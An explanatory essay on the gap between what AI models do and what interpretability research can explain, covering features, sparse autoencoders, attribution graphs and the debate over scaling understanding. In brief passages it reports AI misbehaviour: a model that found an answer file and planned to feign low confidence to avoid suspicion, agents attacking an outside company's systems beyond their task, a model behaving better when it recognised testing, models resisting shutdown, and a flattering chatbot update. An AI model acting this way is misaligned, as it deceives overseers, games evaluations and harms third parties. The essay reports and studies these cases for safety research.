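# The interpretability gap: why understanding of AI models lags behind their use, and how AI agents widen it

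## What it means to understand an AI model, and what the gap is

The interpretability gap is the difference between what deployed AI systems do and what anyone can reliably explain about why they do it. These systems are mostly large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the agents that companies build from them. Developers can measure how often a model fixes a bug or answers a medical question correctly. But they can usually explain only part of how it reached a particular answer, and less when it works for hours on its own with other software. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by what happens inside it.

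### How a language model works

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A small program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 300-word answer takes roughly 400 runs.

During a run, the text passes through a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, combines them with fixed numbers, called weights, and passes on a new list. A modern model has trillions of weights, according to a guide to interpretability tools on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In a toy network with three neurons, the activations might be (0.8, 0, 0.35), while in a real model each list has thousands of entries. The weights are the same for every user, but the activations depend on the text and are lost after the run unless someone saves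 them.

An automatic training procedure sets a model's weights, starting from random values. It gives the model a passage, compares its prediction for the next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real token more likely. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text, and later rounds of training reward good answers and completed tasks. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, compares this to growing a plant. The grower picks the species and supplies water and a trellis, but cannot say where each leaf will end up. Amodei writes that developers likewise choose the architecture, the data and the training method, but the mechanisms that emerge surprise them too. In a food delivery app, a programmer can find the lines of code that let customers tip the driver, because another programmer wrote them,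 but a language model that summarises a contract contains no such lines for summarising.

The parts of an AI model don't come with labels. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, which mean nothing until they are combined, with a few exceptions like "I". But nobody knows the rules by which neurons combine.

People often call such a model a black box, which conflates two claims, that nobody can look inside and that nobody fully understands what is there. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) notes that the first is true only for a customer who sends text to a company's server and gets text back. Anyone with the weights can read the model's internal state layer by layer. Henry compares the model to the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists completely mapped its 302 neurons in the 1980s but still argue about how it works. Henry means this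 as reassurance that incomplete understanding is normal in a young field, but it also shows how little a complete wiring diagram settles, even for a very small nervous system.

### What counts as an explanation

Most of what anyone knows about deployed models comes from behavioural testing, which gives a model tasks and records what it does. But a test result covers only the tasks in the test, and how the model does on a new task depends on why it succeeded on those. In one case from 2017, an image recogniser that seemed to have learned to spot horses was detecting a copyright tag on the horse pictures. Deception makes the problem worse. Amodei compares testing a model for deception to asking people whether they are terrorists. He says the questioner might learn something from how they answer, but would be foolish to rely on it.

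Explaining a model's output to users is different from understanding how the model works. A bank that turns down a mortgage may have a legal duty to give its reasons, and Amodei notes that this duty keeps lenders from using opaque models for some of these decisions. A common technique is to vary the application a little (a higher income, a smaller loan) and report which changes would have altered the outcome. That may be all the applicant needs, and it doesn't require examining the model's internals. A chatbot can also explain its own answer on request, usually in good prose, but the explanation may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

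Interpretability tries to explain the computation that produces a model's answers. The best evidence for such an explanation is that changing the supposed cause changes the result. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. The concept "France" appeared in the model's activations, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside the model, it answered with the yuan. This explains one step in one answer, and the evidence for it is much stronger than plausibility alone.

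Researchers call methods that examine a model's internals white-box methods, and methods that use only its inputs and outputs black-box methods. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is an output, though it may seem to offer a view inside the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a statement of the current aims of Anthropic's interpretability team, therefore counts reading it among the black-box methods and reserves "white-box" for inspecting activations.

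### From a model to an agent

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to move a dentist appointment to next week. The model first writes a chain of thought, noting that it needs to check the person's calendar and then the clinic's free slots. It then makes a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a program, here the calendar, and specifies what it should do. Ordinary software runs the program and adds the result to the model's input. The calendar is open on Tuesday and Thursday. The model makes a second call to get the clinic's openings, which are Tuesday at nine and Thursday at four, and a third to book the Thursday slot.

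An agent is a model that runs in a loop like this, acting through tools, receiving the results and acting again. Its trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and observations in one run, and the transcript is the written record of that sequence. The transcript normally contains the written reasoning, the tool calls and the results, but it omits the activations, any thinking the model did without writing it out, and the state of the clinic's booking system beyond what the calls returned.

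Now the user asks why the agent picked Thursday. The reason may be in the chain of thought, or it may be in a memory file, where a session in March stored a note that this person dislikes mornings. In the second case, even a perfect account of the model's weights would not answer the question, because the weights never contained the note.

### Gaps in depth, time and scope

The term "interpretability gap" covers three shortfalls. The gap in depth is the part of a model's computation that no one can explain. The gap in time is the period after a model's release when people already depend on it but explanations are not yet available. The gap in scope exists because interpretability methods mostly explain a model, while companies deploy systems of models, tools and stored memory. The size of each gap can differ within the same system.

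Estimates of how much researchers understand about AI models vary widely. In 2025 Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features (patterns of activation that stand for a concept a person can name) in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would put the share found at about 3% at most. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, published a much higher figure in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a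 summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

Cammarata's ninety percent and Hilton's hundredth of one percent can both be honest estimates, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts the parts of the network for which a person can say what they respond to. Hilton's figure covers the network's workings as a whole, including what it does with all those parts together. Knowing that a neuron responds to the *Titanic* helps explain an answer about shipwrecks but leaves most of it unexplained. The second kind of measure matters more for the gap as defined here, though nobody has an agreed way to calculate it. Cammarata concedes that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

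Cammarata's essay also contains the best example of a system that does well on depth and badly on time. Interpretability researchers spent years studying InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, but could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with architectural improvements that later became standard, keeping the size and training data the same, and now finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He calls the result the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. Getting there took about twelve years, and the network he understands is the retrained version, not the original. This is a fine scientific result, but it came far too late for anyone who had to decide in 2014 whether to rely on the original. Even optimists treat timing as the central question. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* expresses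 confidence that researchers can build the necessary tools, but leaves open whether they can do so before superintelligent models are in wide use.

By contrast, Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected organisations in 2026, in time to include the findings in the system card, the report that a developer publishes about a new model. In one test, the model came across a file with the correct answers. The researchers used a second AI model that turns activations into English, and it described a plan to give the right answer with low confidence, since high confidence would look suspicious. Mythos then did so. The explanation was prompt and useful but shallow, since the translating model is itself a neural network and nobody can explain why it works. Astral Codex Ten warns that such models tend to guess when they lack the answer, and describes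 the current tools as "enough to help around the edges".

The clearest example for scope is from July 2026, when a group of agents that OpenAI had set to work on a coding benchmark instead attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. One agent gave its motive in its chain of thought, which VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote in *Behind the Curtain*: the attack was outside the intended scope, but "task impossible, peers doing it". The "peers" were the other agents, so the explanation of this agent's behaviour lies partly in what the group was doing. The group's behaviour was much harder to explain. The outside investigators had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents".

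### Amodei's essay and its deadline

The current debate goes back largely to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which Amodei published on 24 April 2025. It argues that because nobody designed a model's internal mechanisms, nobody can use them to predict what the model will do or to rule out that it will deceive people or seek power. Behavioural tests cannot rule this out either, because a deceptive model would behave well in them. The same opacity also makes it hard to show that the danger is real. Amodei wrote that there was no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions, and that he could sympathise both with people who found the theoretical arguments compelling and with people who found them laughable. Looking inside models was supposed to resolve this disagreement by detecting deception or power-seeking as it happened.

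Amodei thought that this had become feasible, because researchers could now find millions of features and had begun to trace how one leads to another. He compared the goal to an MRI scan that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a model, including a tendency to lie and weaknesses that let users get round the safeguards. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic had a nearer target, which was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". The press condensed this into a plan to decode AI, as in Gülen's (2025) *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*. The target is narrower, since researchers could detect a problem without knowing its cause, as a doctor can with a tumour.

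Amodei based the deadline on a forecast that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) defines this as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do from a computer, working alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. The dates in the 2025 essay imply that such systems could arrive three to nine years before a dependable way of examining them. The essay therefore describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and argues that total ignorance of how such systems work would be "basically unacceptable".

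As of December 2026, the forecast looks close to right, with a year left in its window. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that the company's GPT-6 Astra could qualify as artificial general intelligence. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is now overtaking human ability "in domain after domain".

Interpretability has not kept pace. Evan Hubinger, who leads the stress-testing of alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. The 2027 target was meant to deliver those interpretability techniques. In the same month, Amodei (2026) called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and warned that AI's growing ability to build its own successors could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

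## Arguments that understanding will fall behind, and the objections

Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and thought interpretability could win it. The case for expecting it to lose has four premises, which no single author sets out together:

1. Capability grows predictably with spending on a known recipe.
2. No comparable recipe turns spending into understanding.
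3. Each new model, architecture or training method changes what researchers have to explain.
4. Money, staff and access to the strongest models favour capability.

If all four premises hold, the gap grows. The argument extrapolates from current trends, so each premise may be only partly true, and the conclusion is no stronger than the weakest premise.

### Spending buys capability

Developers improve language models by training larger networks on more data with more computing power, or compute. A model's error in predicting the next token falls along a smooth curve as compute rises, so developers can estimate a model's error before paying to train it. According to *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Training costs have grown more slowly,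 at 3.5-fold a year, partly because chips now provide more compute per dollar. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in compute since 2010 to higher spending.

Capability has risen too. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index, and the top score has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older type. The faster growth began with the first reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to write a long chain of thought. The premise is therefore a little too simple, because a change in training method seems to have mattered as well as the money.

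It also depends on budgets continuing to grow. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that speeding up the construction of computing capacity further would require dramatic economic changes. But for now, companies know roughly how to use another billion dollars to build a better model.

### Spending does not reliably buy understanding

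For a while, researchers seemed to have a way to scale interpretability by adding compute. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features. More compute allows a larger autoencoder, which finds more features. Anthropic found 30 million features this way.

The features an autoencoder finds leave out information that the model uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, cites a test on OpenAI's GPT-4. When researchers replaced some of the model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about 10% of its compute. The survey also notes that autoencoders are expensive to train on large models, that they assume each concept corresponds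 to a direction in activation space, and that they describe what is present at a layer but not how the model computed it.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind report that they spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which they judged by how closely a given number of features reproduced the activations. The scores improved, but the team could not work out how useful a lower error was. They had predicted that a classifier built on readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. They have since cut back this work and describe near-complete reverse-engineering of a model as still far out of reach.

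Goodfire is more hopeful, arguing that methods which let a model's structure emerge from data have improved with compute throughout machine learning, and that language models can now do the tedious labelling. The DeepMind results don't refute this, since the team still found autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. But interpretability has no curve like the one relating compute to prediction error, so a funder who doubles a team's budget can expect more features but can't predict how many more of the model's actions the team will be able to explain.

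### The models keep changing

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, added ten models to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* between mid-November 2025 and early May 2026. It did not yet have figures for three other recent models. Interpretability work can be much slower than this. In 2023 DeepMind researchers needed months to trace one skill in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, and the parts they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

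Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott recount the Chinchilla case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The article criticises mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour through the particular neurons and circuits that produce it. It also describes a 2021 experiment on BERT, an early language model. Researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different set of sentences. BERT had not changed, so some explanations fail even before a new model is released.

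Changes in the type of model add to the difficulty. Sharkey and colleagues note that most research has covered one kind of image recogniser and text models built like BERT or GPT. Even among GPT-like models, the behaviour that matters now includes long chains of thought and actions in complex environments, and Nanda and colleagues write that most existing techniques struggle with both.

Still, tools carry over to new models better than findings do. The DeepMind team reports that sparse autoencoders did not fail when researchers applied them to the largest models. A new design can also make a network easier to interpret, as it did in Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1. Researchers still have to apply the tools to each model and check the results, which takes real work, but less than starting the science again.

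### Money, staff and access

The best available headcount is from September 2025, when Stephen McAleese estimated the full-time staff of organisations doing technical AI safety research for *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The groups he classes as interpretability add up to 122 people, 40 of them at Anthropic. This total excludes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which he counts under general safety research. Goodfire's separate guess was fewer than 150 people worldwide.

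Both figures are rough. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. One reader inferred from his past revisions that he was probably undercounting safety researchers by 50 to 100%. Even doubled, his figure would be about 250 people. He estimates that technical safety staff as a whole grow by 21% a year, doubling in about three and a half years, while training compute doubles every 5.2 months. Growth in staff and growth in compute aren't directly comparable, and a good idea may need only one person. But the growth rates differ so much that errors in the headcount hardly matter.

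AI companies have reasons to pay for interpretability. In *AI interpretability is further along than I thought*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke gives three: companies can't sell a model that lies or refuses at random, many of their staff fear that AI could destroy humanity, and understanding a model may help them make it more capable. Amodei adds that Anthropic hopes to sell interpretability to industries that will pay for explanations. But *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* treats the link to capability as a danger, and predicts that most of this research will speed up AI development without improving oversight. If so, investing more in interpretability could also speed up the development that understanding has to keep up with.

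Outsiders can inspect only models with public weights, which gives the companies an advantage. But a company's own interpretability researchers can inspect its private models, so the restriction affects who can check the company's explanations more than whether the company can produce them.

Another weakness of the argument as a whole is that it treats capability and understanding as separate. The four premises describe the race between them well as long as people do most of the interpretability research. If AI systems become good enough to do that research, spending on capability would also improve understanding, and the second premise would fail.

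### Measuring the gap

It is unclear whether anyone can measure "falling behind". For capability, METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve for each model, roughly *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *p* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

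METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that, in the original data, the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's later fit, for models since 2023, gives a doubling time of about 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. But METR is running out of tasks long enough to test the best models. It calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and it timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had been scored as successes, according to Metavert.

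Capability researchers at least agree on what a higher score means, but interpretability researchers use several measures, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

| Yardstick | What counts as progress | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | People can label a larger share of a model's neurons or features | A label tells people when a part is active, but not what the model does with it |
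| Reconstruction | The model works almost as well on the extracted features as on its own activations | Nobody knows how small the error has to be |
| Intervention | An explanation correctly predicts what happens when researchers alter part of the model | Other parts may compensate for the change |
| Blind audit | Investigators find a flaw that colleagues planted in the model | Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones |
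| Practical payoff | A method beats simpler ones at a useful job | The method may work without anyone understanding why |

Sparse autoencoders improved on coverage and reconstruction but did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. A steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour, can do well on practical tasks while explaining almost nothing. Nanda and colleagues want to judge all interpretability research by its results on tasks, which can include tests of understanding such as predicting what a small change to a prompt will do. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that in practice teams improve their scores and stop trying to understand the models.

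Sharkey and colleagues treat the lack of agreed criteria for success as one of the field's open problems. Even with such criteria, a percentage of neurons and a number of hours are in different units and can't be subtracted, so a general claim that the gap has doubled or halved would have no clear meaning. The claim that understanding is falling behind can be tested only through a specific question, such as whether auditors find planted flaws in this year's best model as often as they did in last year's. Hubinger's remark that audits are getting hard is informal evidence of this kind.

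### Whether understanding is necessary

Perhaps the gap could grow without doing much harm. People took aspirin for more than seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and engineers built useful steam engines before physicists had a theory of heat. In VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor warns against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that nobody can responsibly use or regulate a system without fully understanding its internals. For most technologies, reliable performance under real conditions is what matters.

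Unlike aspirin, however, a language model may act differently during a test if it recognises the test. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of bad behaviour was 0%. Researchers then subtracted a steering vector to weaken the model's recognition that it was being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. Henry, who is otherwise relaxed about the gap, accepts that passing any number of tests proves nothing about a model that can tell when it is being tested.

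Tests can miss rare failures even in a model that behaves the same everywhere. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 3/*n* of the time. After 3,000 such tests, the failure rate could still be one in a thousand, or a thousand failures in a million uses. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is hard to ensure when people use the model for almost anything.

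Developers also change their products often, whereas aspirin is the same molecule every year. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users and encourage impulsive actions. According to Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before release that the model's behaviour felt "off", but the problem became clear only when users reported it. Goodfire argues that interpretability tools could have traced the testers' unease to a cause. Nobody has shown that they would have, but testing did fail on a widely used product.

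These replies show that behavioural tests are not enough for some purposes, but not that people need a full explanation of the model. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the researchers derived their steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and Nanda and colleagues stress that they had a "highly incomplete understanding" of what was happening inside the model. A chatbot that suggests recipes may need only ordinary testing. The case for deeper understanding is strongest where one failure could do great harm and the model might have a reason to hide its intentions.

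### Whether AI models are too complex to explain

Hendrycks and Hiscott go further, arguing that mechanistic explanation is probably the wrong goal for AI models. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following individual molecules, and drivers often can't explain why they chose one parking space over another. A model's behaviour likewise results from countless weak interactions between its parts. If a paragraph could capture what its terabytes of weights do, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same job. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that if simple rules could recognise pedestrians, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

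This is a good argument against explaining a whole model in a few sentences. But people usually want to explain a particular action, and a short explanation can be enough for that. The experiment that swapped "France" for "China" takes two sentences to describe and explains part of an answer from Claude. Goodfire adds that biologists have made progress on complex systems by studying them at several levels, with far worse access than AI researchers have. An AI researcher can record any activation, change it and run the same input again as often as the budget allows.

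Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about edge cases is harder to answer. A short explanation describes the general pattern and leaves out the exceptions, which are often where dangerous behaviour occurs. An explanation that covers 95% of a model's answers may therefore be useful for science but do little to show that the model is safe.

They also call the field's returns to date "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is the saliency map, which is meant to highlight the parts of an image that determined a model's decision. In 2020 researchers set some of a model's layers to random values and found that the maps barely changed, so the maps could not have depended much on what the model had learned. That result is damaging for saliency maps, but the verdict on the whole field is too harsh. Nanda and colleagues, who are themselves disappointed in the ambitious programme, credit interpretability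 with discovering that models plan ahead and with helping to explain why some models resisted shutdown.

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead propose representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. Researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott support working at this level by noting that models often behave much the same after entire layers are removed. Representation engineering also works on a model's internals, so they disagree with mechanistic interpretability mostly about the right level of detail.

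A more radical objection is that the quickest way to find out what some systems will do is to run them. This seems most plausible for an agent, whose next action depends on how its environment responds. But the objection rules out only exact prediction. An investigator may still be able to learn that an agent intends to cheat without predicting each command it will type.

Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* falls between the two camps. He expects that human researchers will never make interpretability truly reliable, but he considers it one useful safeguard among several. He would probably choose something simpler first, such as monitoring the chain of thought. His prediction about reliability is tentative, because a new way of training models could change the problem and he doesn't feel able to judge what large numbers of AI systems doing research might achieve.

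## Laboratory studies that take a model apart

Whether AI models are too complex to explain is partly an empirical question, and researchers have spent years taking models apart to answer it. They need a unit of analysis, a part of the network that does one job a person can name. The obvious candidate is the neuron. Each layer of a language model has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons, which processes the information at each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a list of numbers that passes from layer to layer.

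Early results on neurons were discouraging. One neuron in the image recogniser InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. Language models looked worse. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small single-layer model and had a person score, out of 14, how well its neurons could be explained. The median neuron got 0, Cammarata recalls, because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. For years most researchers attributed polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which a model stores more features than a layer has dimensions, so that the features overlap.

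### Superposition in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two dimensions, but the model needs three features: "French", "legal" and "angry". It can give them three directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

*v*₁ = (1, 0), *v*₂ = (−½, √3/2), *v*₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

A later layer measures how active a feature is by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is cos 120° = −0.5. If French is the only feature present in a text, the activation is *v*₁ and the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A threshold at zero then correctly picks out French as the only active feature.

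If the text is French and legal, the activation is *v*₁ + *v*₂ = (½, √3/2). The readings for "French" and "legal" are then both 0.5, half their true strength, and the reading for "angry" is −1. A threshold of zero still identifies the right two features, but a threshold of 0.6 misses both. If all three features are active, their directions sum to (0, 0), which is also the activation for a text with none of them.

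A layer can store more features than it has dimensions only when those features are rarely active together. Real layers have much more room than toy models. In 4,096 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016, and the interference from 100 active features adds up to only about 0.16. A layer that size could store far more than 4,096 features, as long as few are active on any one token.

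This makes the numbers hard to interpret. In the example, the first number rises with "French" and falls with both "legal" and "angry", and the second depends on both "legal" and "angry". Neither number has a meaning of its own, although together they represent all three features.

### Sparse autoencoders and the remainder

If a model does store features this way, researchers have to recover the directions before they can study anything else. They use a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation *x* by

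*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a fixed bias, each *d* is the direction of one feature, and each *f* is a number, zero or greater, for how active that feature is. The autoencoder computes the *f* values afresh for every activation, but the directions stay the same. The number of features *n* can run into the millions, far more than the number of dimensions. Training adjusts everything to minimise

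‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, that grows as the autoencoder uses more features. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more directions than dimensions could reconstruct activations perfectly from meaningless combinations of directions. If λ is too high, the autoencoder uses very few features and reconstructs activations badly.

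The training does not depend on what the features mean, so researchers or another language model label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The human rater scored the features that Bricken and colleagues found in the one-layer model much higher than the neurons, which persuaded much of the field to adopt the method.

The difference *x* − *x̂* is the part of the activation that the features don't explain. To see how much it matters, researchers replace *x* with *x̂* in the model, as in the GPT-4 test described earlier. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model perform as badly as one trained on less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying how features interact requires inserting autoencoders at many layers, which could degrade the model further.

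Bushnaq thought many people had missed this because papers report the rise in prediction error, or loss, on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. To estimate roughly how much worse, suppose loss falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.05, close to an early estimate. The first rise then undoes about a 300-fold increase in compute, and the second only about an eightfold one. Neel Nanda agreed with the general point but replied that the right curve relating loss to compute is usually hard to find for a given model, so such conversions are imprecise.

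The part that the autoencoder drops might be harmless noise. It might also contain rare concepts that the autoencoder had no room for, or computation that isn't a sum of a few directions, and researchers can't easily tell which. This limits what they can conclude when they search for a feature and don't find it. If no feature for deception turns up, for example, the model may still represent deception in the dropped part.

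### Attribution graphs

To explain an answer, researchers also need to know how some features give rise to others, and their main tool for this is the attribution graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether it first worked out "Texas" or had just memorised the phrase.

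To build a replacement model, they first train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate what Haiku's blocks of neurons compute, but with features in place of neurons. Unlike an autoencoder, which redescribes activations at one point, a transcoder reproduces a step of the computation. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features across all layers. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, also applies it to a smaller model with 18 layers.

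Next they run the prompt through both networks. The imitation is never exact, so they record each discrepancy and add it back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also copy Haiku's attention patterns and hold them fixed. The corrected imitation matches Haiku closely, but only on this prompt.

Each active feature becomes a node in the graph, and an arrow between two nodes shows how much the first contributed to the second. Because attention is fixed, contributions add up. An arrow's weight is the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of its connection to the second.

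The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers delete the nodes and arrows that contribute little to the answer, then group features with related meanings by hand. In the simplified graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "say Austin". There is also a shortcut that bypasses "Texas". Haiku therefore reasons in two steps here, but also relies partly on association.

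All of this describes the imitation, so the researchers finally intervened in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku named something other than a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

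More surprisingly, Haiku sometimes planned a rhyme before writing the line, though Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to improvise and settle on one only at the end. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. When the researchers suppressed these features there and added one for "green", the likely last word changed. The same intervention at any other token had no effect. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, they couldn't tell whether Haiku was not planning or the transcoder lacked the features to show it.

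### How often the graphs work, and what they omit

The researchers say that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, an informal figure based on their own judgement of what counts as satisfying. They chose the published cases from these successes and call them a biased sample. They say that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

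Anthropic estimated that each graph also takes a few hours of human effort, for a prompt of only tens of words. Its post about the two papers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that the company's researchers "don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

One limitation is that the method holds attention fixed, so a graph can't show why attention picked out the word "Dallas", only what Haiku did with the word's information after it had moved to the end of the sentence. This hardly matters in a nine-word prompt. But when a model has read a long contract and relied on one clause, the choice of clause may be the main thing that needs explaining.

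The interventions are also somewhat weaker evidence than they look. The method fixes activations in the layers before a chosen point, so some of the predicted effects are bound to appear in those layers. Beyond that point, a chain of several arrows in the graph may have no counterpart in the real model, a problem the researchers call "mechanistic unfaithfulness". They therefore give the most weight to changes in Haiku's final answer, as with "Sacramento", and settled their labels and groupings before measuring the effects. This is good evidence for the main cases, but the finer detail of a graph is closer to a hypothesis.

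### Bigger tools and disappointing tests

Researchers outside the company can't repeat this work on Claude, because its weights are private. The largest public set of such tools is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025. It provides autoencoders and transcoders for the Gemma 3 family of open models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion weights. The tools together have more than a trillion weights, far more than the models they describe. The release shows that dictionaries of features can be built for mid-sized models. It is less clear whether they are worth building, and the strongest evidence against them comes from DeepMind's own interpretability team.

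In March 2025 the team reported the test mentioned earlier, in which autoencoders detected harmful intent less well than a simple baseline. The baseline was a probe, a classifier trained on the model's raw activations. The researchers trained classifiers on one set of harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on prompts of a different kind, including jailbreaks, which are written to get around a model's safeguards. A feature that really represented harmful requests should have worked on both sets.

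The probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and new prompts. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit its training examples. A classifier that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions, and it performed worse on the new prompts than the probe trained on the original activations. So in this case, at least, the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct contained information about harmful intent, which matters for safety.

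The task favoured the probe in one respect, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples. An autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows what to look for. But autoencoders have done badly elsewhere too. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford, notes that they fell behind even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in a model and steering its output. It also repeats the complaint that training them relies more on intuition than on established methods.

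Good scores on the standard measures are also weak evidence that features reflect what a model has learned. Researchers have trained autoencoders on language models with random, untrained weights, and the resulting features scored about as well on common summary measures as those from trained models. A random network has learned nothing, so part of the apparent success must come from patterns in the text. The evidence is stronger for features that work in an intervention, like "Texas", because that is a much harder test.

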